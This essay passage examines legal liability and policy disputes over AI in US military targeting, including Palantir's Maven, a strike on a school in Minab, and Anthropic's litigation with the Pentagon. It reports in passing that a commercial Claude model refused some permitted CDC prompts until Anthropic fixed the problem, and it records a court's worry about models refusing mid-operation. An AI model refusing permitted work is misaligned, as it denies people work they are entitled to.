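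A supplier can also invoke the government-contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. The defence suits the helicopter door in *Boyle* better than a language model, because nobody writes precise specifications for a general-purpose model's answers. Giving the warning is useful even if the defence fails. The engineer in the harbour case told the buyer that his search missed one scanned record in ten, which would put his company in a much better position than one that had kept quiet.

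Finally, the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and judges sometimes dismiss the whole case as a result. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit on these grounds by five men who accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a flight-planning company, of helping the CIA fly them to be tortured. A family from Minab would face the same problem, since they would need Maven's records to show that the software contributed to the strike.

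### Knowingly helping with a crime

Company staff can face criminal charges if they knowingly help someone commit a war crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because he knew what the gas was for. A Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat in 2005 for selling Iraq the ingredients for chemical weapons. For ordinary assistance, the International Criminal Court's statute requires more than knowledge, because the helper must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. All of these tests require that a crime took place, and a mistaken strike usually isn't a crime.

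Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, argues that the United States committed war crimes in Iran by approving AI-generated targets in large numbers without meaningful review, and that Anthropic employees could face prosecution. The public record doesn't establish that Claude generated the targets or that officers approved them in this way. Prosecutors would also have to show what the employees knew, and Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. But a supplier that reads credible reports of a pattern of unlawful strikes and changes nothing will find it harder to claim it didn't know about later ones.

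### What Palantir says it owes

Palantir maintains, in its reply about Minab and elsewhere, that its customers are responsible for the data and the choice of targets. Few people would want a software company to be able to overrule a general.

An officer can be responsible for the decision to attack while the supplier is responsible for the tool, just as a carmaker is still responsible for the brakes when a driver is responsible for a crash. Palantir's engineers help decide whether the date of the last observation appears beside a target's label, whether a warning stays attached when someone copies the record, and how much effort it takes to see the alternatives. They make these choices long before a war, and they may understand the tool's weaknesses better than any officer does.

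No public evidence shows that a defect in Maven caused the Minab strike. The most important evidence would be what Palantir told its users. If its training or demonstrations led officers to believe that Maven would flag outdated records, the company shares responsibility for their misplaced trust. The fault lies with the commanders if they relied on Maven to do this after Palantir warned them that it wouldn't.

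### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic took a different position from Palantir's by trying to limit what the military could do with its product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, since March 2025. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million.

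In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then made "any lawful use" a condition of all the department's AI contracts.

When Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both essential and a danger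 to national security.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running in Maven. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

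Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, with opposite results.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation in March | Refused on 8 April to suspend it |
| Main ruling | Struck it down on 27 August | Upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |

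Judge Rita Lin's first ruling also halted Trump's order to the agencies, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In August she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand and had misused the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

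The Washington court was more deferential from the start. Its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traces the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim, Reuters reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

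Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the second law stands until the court acts.

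### Why neither limit covered strikes planned by people

Neither of Anthropic's limits, on surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude on the Minab target file. The surveillance limit didn't apply because the school was in Iran. Amodei's February statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. A weapon is outside that definition if a person approves the strike, even after only two seconds of review. The same statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses that Anthropic supports.

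Anthropic chose not to interfere with these uses. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Anthropic also had no way to police the exceptions, because they existed only in the contract and the company could not access the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for users' prompts.

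Batt makes the best criticism of Anthropic's limits, calling them "meager" because people can approve a machine's targets without really reviewing them. The company said its models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, but the same unreliability affects a summary that nobody has time to check. Anthropic could answer that a human reviewer catches at least some errors, while a fully autonomous weapon has no reviewer. The strength of that answer depends on how much time and evidence the reviewer has, and the contract terms described in the ruling set no minimum for either.

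### Whether a supplier should limit an elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and if every supplier set its own rules, an officer might have to remember which model may be used for which task. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product.

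The Washington court's majority worried that an overly constrained model could shut down in the middle of an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. That finding addresses deliberate interference, but not a model that refuses a request because of its training. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon can test a model for such refusals before installing it.

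Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, his objection to that arrangement is fair, because nobody should have to call a supplier while missiles are in the air. But a fixed limit that both sides accept before signing would not require case-by-case permission.

One argument for such limits is that a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits were based on how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. Companies routinely refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon has now done. But this also means such limits offer little protection, because a supplier that keeps its own product out of a use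 can't prevent that use if a competitor will sell without the condition.

A supplier's right to refuse is reasonable, but it is a poor substitute for law. A legislature should set the rules for how carefully officers must check a model's output, because it can bind every supplier as well as the military.

The White House has moved control towards the government. Its June memorandum tells agencies to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing a system that forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the policy as a ban on "kill switches". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails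 on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum's support for civil liberties is only lip service.

The rule that the government must approve changes to a model affects who answers for errors. If a supplier discovers that its model omits civilian sites from summaries, it can't install a fix until the government approves. Officials who fail to act on a documented warning would then be responsible for mistakes that the fix would have prevented.

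### What legislators and diplomats have proposed

In July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth asking for the Minab report, a briefing and a plan to prevent a recurrence (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They said the strike, if the reported toll was right, would be the US military's largest civilian-casualty incident since 1991. They questioned whether the military had enough targeting staff, databases that could exchange information and adequate technical safeguards. They did not mention AI. The omission fits the evidence that the error began in a database, but it let the Pentagon answer without disclosing what Maven or Claude had contributed.

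The House defence bill's provision on targeting software and the July bill on verifying AI-generated targets deal with AI more directly. According to public reports, both would regulate how the military prepares a strike, and neither would compensate victims or make it easier to sue a supplier. They could still help claimants indirectly, because proving that an officer broke a specific rule is easier than proving that he was careless.

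The White House memorandum may have a similar effect. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. An officer who fielded a model without the standard tests would struggle to argue that relying on it was reasonable. But those methods may stay secret, since the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

International talks have produced no binding rule specifically for decision-support software. The long-running negotiations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, according to The Next Web.

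Several voluntary declarations do cover software that informs strikes. Dozens of states have endorsed a US-led 2023 declaration on responsible military AI, which covers more than weapons. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed principles that included human responsibility and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories gave victims of a mistaken strike no new right to claim compensation or see the evidence.
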